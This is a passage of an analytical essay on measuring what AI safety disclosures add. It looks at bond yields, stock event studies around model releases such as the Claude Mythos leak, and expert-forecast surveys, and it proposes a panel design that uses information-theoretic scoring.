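Inflation-protected yields for the period from 10 to 20 years ahead fell by 0.098 percentage points per release, compared with other dates. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2 and investors did not change their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome, they lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 points. If their growth forecast did not change, they lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Changes in uncertainty seem to have contributed little to the fall.

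Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 1.47 points of annual growth, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are implausible.

In this model, an extreme outcome can be either human extinction or such abundance that nobody needs money. The model treats the two alike because a bond would be worthless to its owner in either case. Yields would therefore fall if a system card persuaded investors that AI was less likely to cause a catastrophe, or if a release made unlimited wealth seem less likely.

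At long maturities, ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-protected bonds of the same maturity. Changes in the chance of an extreme outcome would have raised both prices in the same proportion, so they cannot be the whole explanation. Investors may also have come to expect less inflation.

Other economists have proposed reasons why yields could fall even if AI raises growth. The gains may go to shareholders while bondholders become poorer. Wealthy households may save most of their gains and bid up the price of safe assets. Faster growth may also make the US government more likely to repay its debts, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts against this explanation. The fall in yields suggests that investors learned something about AI's economic effects, but it doesn't show whether any of that came from safety tests.

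### Winners, losers and delayed reactions

For most of the window, the S&P 500 and the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia moved no more around the releases than around random dates. An index can hide gains and losses that cancel out, as can average returns in the later US stress tests.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures each company's exposure to AI by how closely its shares tracked growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models. Around releases by leading developers, the shares of the most exposed companies beat those of the least exposed by 1.7 percent over five days. After adjustment for common stock-market factors, the difference was 0.9 percent and significant only at the 10 percent level.

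Share prices can take days to reflect the news in a release. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but Taboga (2026) finds in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outsiders had analyzed the model and seen how many people were using it. Nvidia's shares lost 17 percent, apparently because DeepSeek's low reported costs made investors doubt future demand for chips. A three-day window around the release would have missed this reaction.

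Share prices reacted at once when another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The largest falls were at two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (35 percent) and MiniMax (17 percent). Taboga does not adjust these returns for market moves and warns that both periods contained other major news. If the releases caused the falls, investors were reacting to costs and competition, so neither reaction provides much information about safety.

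*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports a formal event study of Anthropic announcements in early 2026. Around 24 February, trading roughly doubled in the shares of eight companies that service older computer systems, which investors might have expected AI to replace. Trading also doubled in the control group of seven software and infrastructure companies, so the increase was not specific to the companies under apparent threat. The service companies' average return was close to zero.

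### The case of Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to a pure test disclosure, because Anthropic announced what the model could do without putting it on general sale. The news came out in stages. On 27 March 2026, investors were reacting to a *Fortune* report that Anthropic had accidentally left draft documents in a public data store, including one that described a new model with much better results on cybersecurity tests. By late that morning, shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, were down 5 percent, a fall that *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) attributes to the report. Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk* gives full-session losses of 7 and 6 percent, respectively.

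On 7 April, Anthropic announced that the model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave a group of companies access to it for defensive work in a program called Project Glasswing. Webull reports that shares of two launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, rose. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reports that they fell again two days later.

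A rough abnormal return is the share's return minus the market's, which is the same as setting a = 0 and b = 1 in the market model. The news aggregator ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* reports that the S&P 500 fell about 1 percent on 27 March. CRN reports that the broader indexes rose on 9 April, so the abnormal return that day is even lower than the raw return.

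| Day in 2026 | CrowdStrike return (%) | Palo Alto Networks return (%) | Market | Rough abnormal returns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March, after the leak | −7 | −6 | About −1% | About −6 and −5 |
| 7 April, announcement | +6.2 | Almost +5 | – | – |
| 9 April | −7.5 | −3.9 | Up | Below −7.5 and −3.9 |

The March estimates do not depend much on b. If b is 1.5, meaning that the shares normally move 1.5 percent for each 1 percent move in the market, the abnormal returns are −5.5 and −4.5 percent. The moves are also large for these shares, since CrowdStrike's gain on 7 April was its largest in over six months. But they come from one series of related news events and a few companies whose shares tend to move together, so they are weak evidence about AI disclosures in general.

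Even the direction of the reaction depends on the event window. Returns on 7 April alone suggest that investors welcomed the announcement, while those on 9 April suggest the opposite. The combined return for these two days, excluding 8 April, is about −2 percent for CrowdStrike and +1 percent for Palo Alto Networks.

The losses on 9 April fit fairly well with a fear of competition from AI, since customers may buy fewer security products if an AI model can find flaws cheaply. The security company Zscaler, which was not a named partner, lost 11.4 percent. Software companies whose main business is not security also lost heavily that day, including Snowflake (11.8 percent) and ServiceNow (7.9 percent), which suggests a wider worry that AI will replace software.

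News of danger could have raised these share prices. After the leak, analysts at the investment firm Stephens argued that such a model would probably lead to more attacks and so make security products more important. By that logic, an alarming test result would be good news for CrowdStrike, and bad news only if investors thought existing products could no longer stop the attacks. The share prices of likely victims would reflect the danger more directly, but attacks could hit almost any company, and the expected loss at each would be small.

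The leak makes the April reaction a poor measure of what the announcement added. Investors had known for 11 days that Anthropic had a model with unusual cybersecurity skills, and the launch partners had been using it since March (Mosk 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). The April returns therefore reflect only what the leak had left out and the news of the partnerships. That news alone could explain the partners' gains on 7 April.

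Investors may also have overreacted. Stephens suggested this in March, and CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won't 'Reshape Cybersecurity'* argued in April that finding flaws is a small part of what the large security companies sell. If they were right, the shares should have recovered. The shares did rise on 7 April, but this may not have been a recovery, because the gain coincided with new information and the shares soon fell again. Over a longer period, the same noise that hides any lasting effect of bank stress tests would make it hard to tell whether investors had overreacted.

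As with banks, better evidence about accuracy comes from outside the stock market. Mosk reports that independent tests by British and US government bodies put Mythos well ahead of the public models. Mosk also found that companies with access more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies without access. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, relative to Chinese companies. These comparisons are imperfect because Anthropic chose who got access and Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules. Still, they test whether the model could do what Anthropic said, which the security companies' share prices do not.

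### How AI disclosures differ from bank results

| | US bank stress tests | AI system cards |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares | Most tested banks or their parents | Anthropic since November 2026, Google through Alphabet, not yet OpenAI |
| Who chooses the date | The supervisor | The developer |
| What comes out at the same time | Often nothing else about the bank | Usually the product |
| Firms per release | 19 in 2009, 32 in 2026 | Usually one |
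| Who bears the losses | Shareholders first | Mostly outsiders |

Anthropic had no listed shares during the Mythos events. It began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, when its shares opened 34 percent above the offer price, then lost more than half of that gain by mid-afternoon (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). An estimation window of 120 trading days starting that day would run until about May 2027, and trading in its first weeks would hardly be normal.

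Before the listing, the public learned Anthropic's valuation mainly from funding rounds. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) lists valuations of $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. The Mythos leak and announcement both came between those dates, but Anthropic's annualized sales also rose from $14 billion to more than $47 billion. Nobody could tell from two valuations three months apart how much of the increase, if any, came from Mythos.

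OpenAI still has no listed shares, though it filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026 (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*) and expects to be ready for it in 2027 (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Futures on unlisted developers trade on cryptocurrency exchanges. Around the Kimi K3 release, futures on Anthropic fell 1.8 percent and those on OpenAI fell 5 percent, but Taboga warns that thin trading may limit how informative these prices are. Alphabet's shares trade heavily, but Google's AI models are only one part of its business.

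The choice of date matters because a developer can postpone a release until its test results improve or publish them alongside good news, while a bank cannot ask the Federal Reserve to delay a bad result. Andrews and Farboodi found no significant pattern in the weekdays of the 30 releases. This is mild evidence against timing around regular market events, but it does not show whether developers wait for good test results.

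The product launch causes a more basic problem, because the share price reacts to the launch and the system card together. Suppose a new model adds 4 percent to a developer's value through future sales, and a danger described in its system card takes away 1 percent. The shares rise by 3 percent, just as they would if the sales were worth 3 percent and the card contained no news. From 2013 to 2019, US regulators avoided part of this problem by releasing the DFAST stress-test results about a week before their decisions on dividends. An AI developer could similarly publish its test results a week before announcing a model's release date and price.

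An AI test result could raise or lower the share price. A high score on a hacking test is a sign of danger, but it may also indicate programming skill that customers will pay for. A bank's stressed capital ratio is less ambiguous, because larger projected losses are bad for shareholders.

Researchers can also compare banks because all the results come out on the same night and use the same scenario and scale. AI developers usually publish one at a time, and their tests differ, so researchers cannot rank their results in the same way. Separate dates reduce the clustering that made the 2009 evidence so uncertain, but they help less when releases are as crowded as they were in 2025.

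### Harm that shareholders do not bear

A bank's losses fall first on its shareholders, but the harms that dangerous-capability tests cover would mostly fall on people outside the company. Suppose a test reveals an unexpected 1 percent chance that a model will help criminals do $100 billion of damage while it is on sale, which is an expected damage of $1 billion. If courts made the developer pay for 2 percent of the damage, the expected cost to shareholders would be $20 million, or 0.001 percent of the value of a developer worth $2 trillion. Even if the developer had to pay for all the damage, the expected cost would be 0.05 percent of its value, far too little to detect in a day's return.

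Research on the wider stock market gives a similar impression. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 into four kinds of AI risk and estimated how sensitive each company's shares were to news about each kind. Sensitivity to news about misinformation was consistently related to returns, but sensitivity to news about the other three kinds, including malicious use, was not. This is weak evidence about safety tests because the study uses newspaper coverage rather than test results, but it gives no reason to expect share prices to reflect the risk of misuse reliably.

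Shareholders would care more about a bad result if it had consequences for the developer, such as a regulator blocking the model or large customers refusing to buy it. The developer's share price would then reflect the cost of those consequences, much as bank shares fell when the Federal Reserve objected to a dividend plan. The shares could therefore fall further if officials mistakenly restricted a harmless model than if they ignored a dangerous one.

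### Disclosures an event study could assess

Event studies suit AI news that changes the profits of listed companies, such as a new model that threatens an existing product or a regulator's unexpected decision to stop a model's release. Reports by outside testers would also suit them if they came out on their own dates and concerned a listed developer, although the price reaction would still reflect expected sales as well as safety. If one tester published comparable scores for several listed developers on the same day, researchers could estimate whether the shares of those with better scores gained more. With only a few developers to compare, they would need many such sets of scores.

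An event study would miss most of what a system card contains. If the developer has no listed shares, the study can only use the share prices of its rivals and suppliers. It also cannot separate the effect of a safety finding from that of a product launch on the same day, and it would miss findings that had already leaked. A reassuring result that investors expected would leave prices unchanged, even if officials needed it to decide whether to allow the model's release.

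Some test results are never published, so event studies can't measure how markets would react to them. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes the same problem in event studies of data breaches, which include only the breaches that companies announce. If AI developers publish their reassuring tests and withhold the alarming ones, the average reaction to published results is a poor guide to how markets would react to the alarming ones.

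The results of the tests that most concern the public, such as tests of whether a model could help someone cause mass casualties, are among the least likely to move a share price. Investors may consider the danger remote, and most of the harm would fall on others. Such a result could still change the minds of the scientists and officials who read it, even if the developer's shares did not react.

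## Whether expert forecasts could measure what an AI test disclosure adds

Researchers could ask scientists and officials how probable some event is before a test result comes out, ask again afterwards, and treat the change as their reaction to the result. The event can be a harm to third parties, which share prices mostly don't reflect. The first answer also records what each person expected, which studies of bank stress tests had to infer.

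No published study appears to have used expert forecasts to measure what a system card or a government evaluation adds. But forecasting researchers have tried most parts of the method separately, and one team surveyed the same people before and after the result of an AI safety experiment.

### What experts said a test result would mean

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The median rose to 1.5 percent when the experts assumed that an AI model had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems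 with laboratory experiments.

Together, the two estimates limit how likely the experts can have thought such a result. If p is its probability, consistent beliefs require

0.3 = p × 1.5 + (1 − p) × risk without the result

The last term can't be negative, so p is at most 20 percent. This limit is rough because a group's medians need not be exactly consistent with each other. Most participants expected no model to reach that level until after 2030. But the institute checked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

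If their earlier answers were right, experts who learned this should have raised their estimates to about 1.5 percent. A later survey by the institute gives some reason to doubt that they did. Its 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists gave a median of 0.3 percent for 2028, even though the question also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion of damage. But the two groups differed, and some people in the second may not have heard about o3. Experts may also find a test less alarming once a model has passed it. If so, answers to hypothetical questions overstate how much a result will change people's minds, and researchers need to ask again after the real result.

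Hypothetical questions can still help identify tests that would tell people little. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent, so that result would remove most of the disagreement. Both groups thought that a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks lasting about a day, would not be very informative, since many of them already expected it.

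### Sixty-five forecasters before and after one result

The only before-and-after study of this kind concerns a laboratory trial by Active Site, a nonprofit. Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into a group with only the internet and a group that also had AI models without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 5 of the 76 novices in the internet-only group and 4 of the 77 in the AI group completed all three core tasks.

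In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked the 77 forecasters to predict the results before they were known.

| Median forecast of the success rate (%) | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
| 17 virologists | 30 | 40 |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12 | 27 |
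| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 9 raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

If upward and downward revisions were equally likely and independent, chance would produce a split as uneven as 26 to 9 only about 6 times in 1,000. But the revisions were probably not independent, because the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts. This could explain why the range of estimates narrowed considerably. It explains less well why most revisions were downward, since people drawn toward the middle of a group should move up about as often as down. Other news during the three months could also have lowered the estimates, and the study had no control group to test for this.

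If surprise at the result caused the revisions, the people who had predicted it best should have revised least. But 6 of the 15 most accurate forecasters (40 percent) lowered their estimates, the same proportion as in the whole group. This comparison gives no sign that larger surprises led to more revisions, though 15 people are too few to settle the matter, and even these forecasters may have expected more from the AI models than the trial found.

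It is also unclear how much the forecasters should have revised their estimates. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Someone who had expected a modest benefit could reasonably have left their estimate unchanged.

An alarming result would probably have had a larger effect. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without. Under that assumption, the forecasters' median risk estimate was 0.7 percent.

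### Other records of changing expectations

A survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025 included forecasts of OpenAI's own risk ratings. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median probability of 30 percent that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. The forecasters gave higher probabilities, 60 and 65 percent, to increases in the cybersecurity and model autonomy ratings, and both happened. These figures measure how surprising the ratings were, but not whether the ratings changed anyone's view of the danger.

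The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10. The average rose by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. These changes were small partly because larger individual changes offset each other, with 15 percent of participants raising their answer by more than a point and 11 percent lowering it by more than a point.

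A METR test result came out during that survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. METR measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. When the survey began, the longest tasks that any model completed with 80 percent success were 1.5 hours long, and experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos, so most of the rise expected in 2026 had already happened. Comparing answers from before and after 8 May would roughly measure how experts reacted to the result, though people who answer in a survey's last three days may differ from those who answer earlier.

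Some researchers publish revisions to their own forecasts. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the estimated probability that AI research will be fully automated within a few years, partly because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. A later Redwood post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, describes a revision in the other direction after several coding models beat the author's expectations. Such posts give useful reasons, but researchers write them after seeing the result and choose which releases to discuss.

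Reading alone may not change experts' minds. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts rated their agreement with various statements before and after reading a short text, and their beliefs did not change significantly. But experts have probably already seen most arguments that fit in a short text, while a new test result can contain facts that nobody outside the developer has seen.

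### Bets on AI tests

A prediction market sells contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 20 cents then implies a probability of roughly 20 percent, and the price changes as soon as traders react to news. According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026), the two large public markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, handle billions of dollars in bets a month.

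The popular AI contracts are a poor measure of safety news. DeFi Rate explains that December's contracts on the best AI model depend on the Arena text leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. A dangerous test result would affect the price only if traders thought it would delay a model or make it less popular.

Some prediction markets cover particular tests. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026* concerns METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. A comment there describes an informal poll of METR's own staff about what the figure would be at the end of 2026, using a 50 percent success rate. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68 percent that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29 percent that it would exceed 32 hours. Other testers could poll their staff in the same way before running a test. A result that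 surprised even the staff would be strong evidence that disclosing it told people something new.

Markets could also offer conditional contracts, such as one on whether a major cyberattack will happen if a model passes a hacking test. Markets have been slow to offer them, partly because they must refund every bet if the condition is not met (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Alexander also warns that a conditional probability does not show cause and effect. Attacks might be more likely after a high test score because AI is improving everywhere, not because of the tested model. That matters for deciding whether to block the model, but the score can help predict attacks even if the model does not cause them.

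### Forecasters who are often surprised

The size of a surprise depends on how accurate the forecast was. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did.

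Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had again underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd had forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 percent by September.

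Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. The median forecasts in Epoch AI's survey were very close to the actual results for RE-Bench (1.1 forecast, 1.13 actual) and FrontierMath at the end of 2025 (40 percent forecast, 40.7 percent actual). In the laboratory trial, forecasters expected too much of AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

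If a panel of experts consistently underestimates progress, almost every new model's results will look like news. Suppose successive models score 20, 30 and 40 percent on a test, the experts forecast 42 for the next one, and it scores 50. The result is 8 points above the forecast but on a straight line through the earlier scores. Researchers should therefore also compare results with a simple trend, to distinguish new information from the experts' failure to take account of public results.

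### How much information a revision carries

One way to measure a revision is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a new probability p with an old probability q:

bits = p × log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If an expert's forecast moves from 20 to 60 percent, the move carries 0.6 × log₂(3) + 0.4 × log₂(0.5) ≈ 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 bits. A move from 20 to 25 percent carries about 0.01 bits. The first move is eight times as large in percentage points but carries about fifty times as much information.

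The formula is related to a common way of scoring forecasts, in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the event happens, the expert who moved from 20 to 60 percent scores 1.58 bits more than they would have without revising. If it does not happen, they score 1 bit less. Someone who believes the 60 percent figure therefore expects the revision to add 0.6 × 1.58 − 0.4 × 1, or 0.55 bits, to the score.

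The actual outcomes show whether that expectation was right. Suppose a hundred disclosures each move experts from 20 to 60 percent. If 60 of the events happen, the experts' forecasts improve by an average of 0.55 bits per question. If only 20 happen, the forecasts worsen by an average of 0.48 bits per question, and the disclosures have misled the experts. Beliefs change by the same amount in both cases, so a study that didn't check the outcomes could not distinguish them.

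The measure gives little weight to rare disasters. The biology experts' move from 0.3 to 1.5 percent counts as about 0.02 bits, not much more than a move from 20 to 25 percent. But it raises the estimated yearly risk by 1.2 percentage points, which means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year if the epidemic kills 100,000 people or more. Researchers should report the change in risk alongside the bits, and ask about less extreme events that people can check within a year.

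### A design that borrows from the bank studies

A workable study would begin with a standing panel of 60 experts, because developers often announce models at short notice. Some weeks before an expected release, each expert would privately forecast the test scores and give probabilities for later events. For example, they might estimate the probability that an independent trial within a year will find that the model at least doubles novices' success at a set of laboratory tasks.

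The forecasting questions need careful wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), a forum post about the LEAP survey, pointed out that one question asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each of three descriptions of AI progress. The institute then presented the answers as probabilities. Someone who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid progress" would answer 23, and so would someone who sees a 23 percent chance that everyone will, but only the second person's answer is the probability of rapid progress.

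The developer would give the panel its system card a day before publication. A random half of the experts would see the full card, and the other half, the control group, would see a copy without the test results. Everyone would then answer the questions again, before discussing the card or reading comments on it. The control group is needed because opinions change anyway. *Metaculus* forecasts put artificial general intelligence 50 years away in 2020 and less than ten years away in 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The control group would also show how much of the reaction was to the model itself, since both copies describe it.

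The next table shows how the calculation might look for eight of the experts.

| Expert | Saw the test results? | Before (%) | After (%) | Revision (points) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 20 | 60 | +40 | 0.55 |
| B | Yes | 60 | 20 | −40 | 0.48 |
| C | Yes | 20 | 25 | +5 | 0.01 |
| D | Yes | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| E | No | 20 | 25 | +5 | 0.01 |
| F | No | 60 | 55 | −5 | 0.01 |
| G | No | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
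| H | No | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Ignoring sign, the average revision is 21 points among forecasters who saw the results and 2.5 among those who didn't. The difference of about 19 points corresponds to a bank's absolute CAR in excess of its normal level. With signs included, the averages are only about 1 point and zero because upward and downward revisions largely cancel, which would wrongly suggest that the results contained almost no news.

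Researchers could then test whether larger surprises led to larger revisions:

revision = a + b × (published score − the expert's own forecast of the score)

If a high score indicates danger, b should be positive among the experts who saw the score. It should be close to zero in the control group, because those experts did not know the score. A clearly nonzero b in the control group would suggest that something else links forecasts and revisions, such as a tendency for people with extreme views to moderate them.

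With 30 experts in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points in the size of revisions, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, so the study could detect a difference of about 8 points. This would measure the effect of only one system card, and researchers would have to repeat the study for many releases to learn whether system cards are generally informative. Studies of the 2009 bank stress test have the same limit, because it was a single event regardless of how many banks it covered.

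A year later, the researchers would score both sets of answers against what happened. Outcomes could include the results of independent trials, the results of repeat tests by a government institute, or the discovery of a way around the model's safeguards. Like the outcomes used to backtest bank results, these would be milder than the disaster people most fear, so good scores would not prove that the experts had judged the worst case correctly.

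### Small stakes and borrowed opinions

An expert who answers a survey loses nothing by being wrong, and may not bother to reconsider after a release. Paying for accuracy can help. Suppose an expert receives $100 × (1 − error²), where the error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. An expert who now believes the probability is 60 percent expects $76 from saying so and $60 from repeating an old answer of 20 percent. Such payments work less well when the outcome will not be known for ten years. Markets also work less well on these questions, because traders must tie up money until the contract pays, and people have little reason to bet on a catastrophe they don't expect to survive. On questions that resolve within months, however, a market with real money probably gives people a better reason to be careful than a survey does.

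Experts also copy one another, which makes a panel's agreement look more convincing than it is. If the errors of 30 experts have a correlation of 0.3, their average is only about as reliable as that of three independent people. Keeping answers private limits copying during the study, but it doesn't remove the influence of having read the same papers for years. Markets have the same problem, since every trader can see the price and some follow it.

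AI forecasters could provide a cheap second panel. Alexander reports that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but remain worse than top superforecasters on conditional ones and underestimate AI progress. Researchers could make an unusually clean comparison by giving the system card to one copy of a model and withholding the results from an identical copy. But AI forecasters can also copy existing forecasts. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, cites a finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. An AI panel would also show what a model learned from the card, which may differ from what officials or biologists would learn.

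### Leaks, trust and reassuring results

Some experts will already know the result because they helped with the tests or heard a rumor. They would barely revise their forecasts, which would make the disclosure look uninformative even if it was news to everyone else. Researchers can ask each expert what they have seen and analyze insiders separately. They can also survey the panel twice before the release and use the change between the surveys as a rough measure of leaks. Leaks complicate market studies too, as the early reaction to the Mythos leak showed, but prices are recorded continuously, so researchers can at least see roughly when the news got out.

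Experts may trust a tester too much and revise their forecasts sharply after a flawed test, or trust it too little and ignore a good one. Markets can also trust a flawed test, as when bank shares rose after the 2010 European test that passed Allied Irish Banks. With a panel, researchers could examine trust more directly by asking each expert how likely an independent tester is to reproduce the result, then comparing the answers with actual repeat tests.

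A reassuring test result may rightly change expert forecasts very little, even when the test is informative. Suppose experts think a model has a 5 percent chance of causing serious harm and a 95 percent chance of passing a safety test. They would lower their estimate of the risk to 3 percent after a pass and raise it to 43 percent after a failure, which is consistent with the original estimate because 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 43 = 5. A pass provides only 0.007 bits of information and a failure 0.91, so the expected information from the test is 0.95 × 0.007 + 0.05 × 0.91, or about 0.05 bits. Judging the test by the reaction to a pass would understate its value about sevenfold. Researchers can avoid this by asking people in advance how they would react to each possible result, although the o3 example suggests that people may overestimate their reactions. Ordinary market prices have the same weakness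 because they reflect only the reaction to the result that happened.

If officials judged a developer by the reaction to its disclosures, the developer would have a reason to stage surprises. It could hint that a model was weak and then publish a high score, or hold back routine findings until it had something dramatic. It could also change what it reports. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk categories in 2025, the forecasters' question about that rating had no answer. Outsiders should therefore choose the questions, and nobody should reward a developer for large forecast revisions. Officials could instead reward accuracy, as measured by the later check against outcomes.

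Staging a surprise should also become less effective with repetition. If a developer's system cards keep shifting estimates in the same direction, experts can anticipate the next shift and adjust their forecasts beforehand. Traders can learn to do this too, but a market gives the developer's staff another reason to stage a surprise, because they could bet on it.
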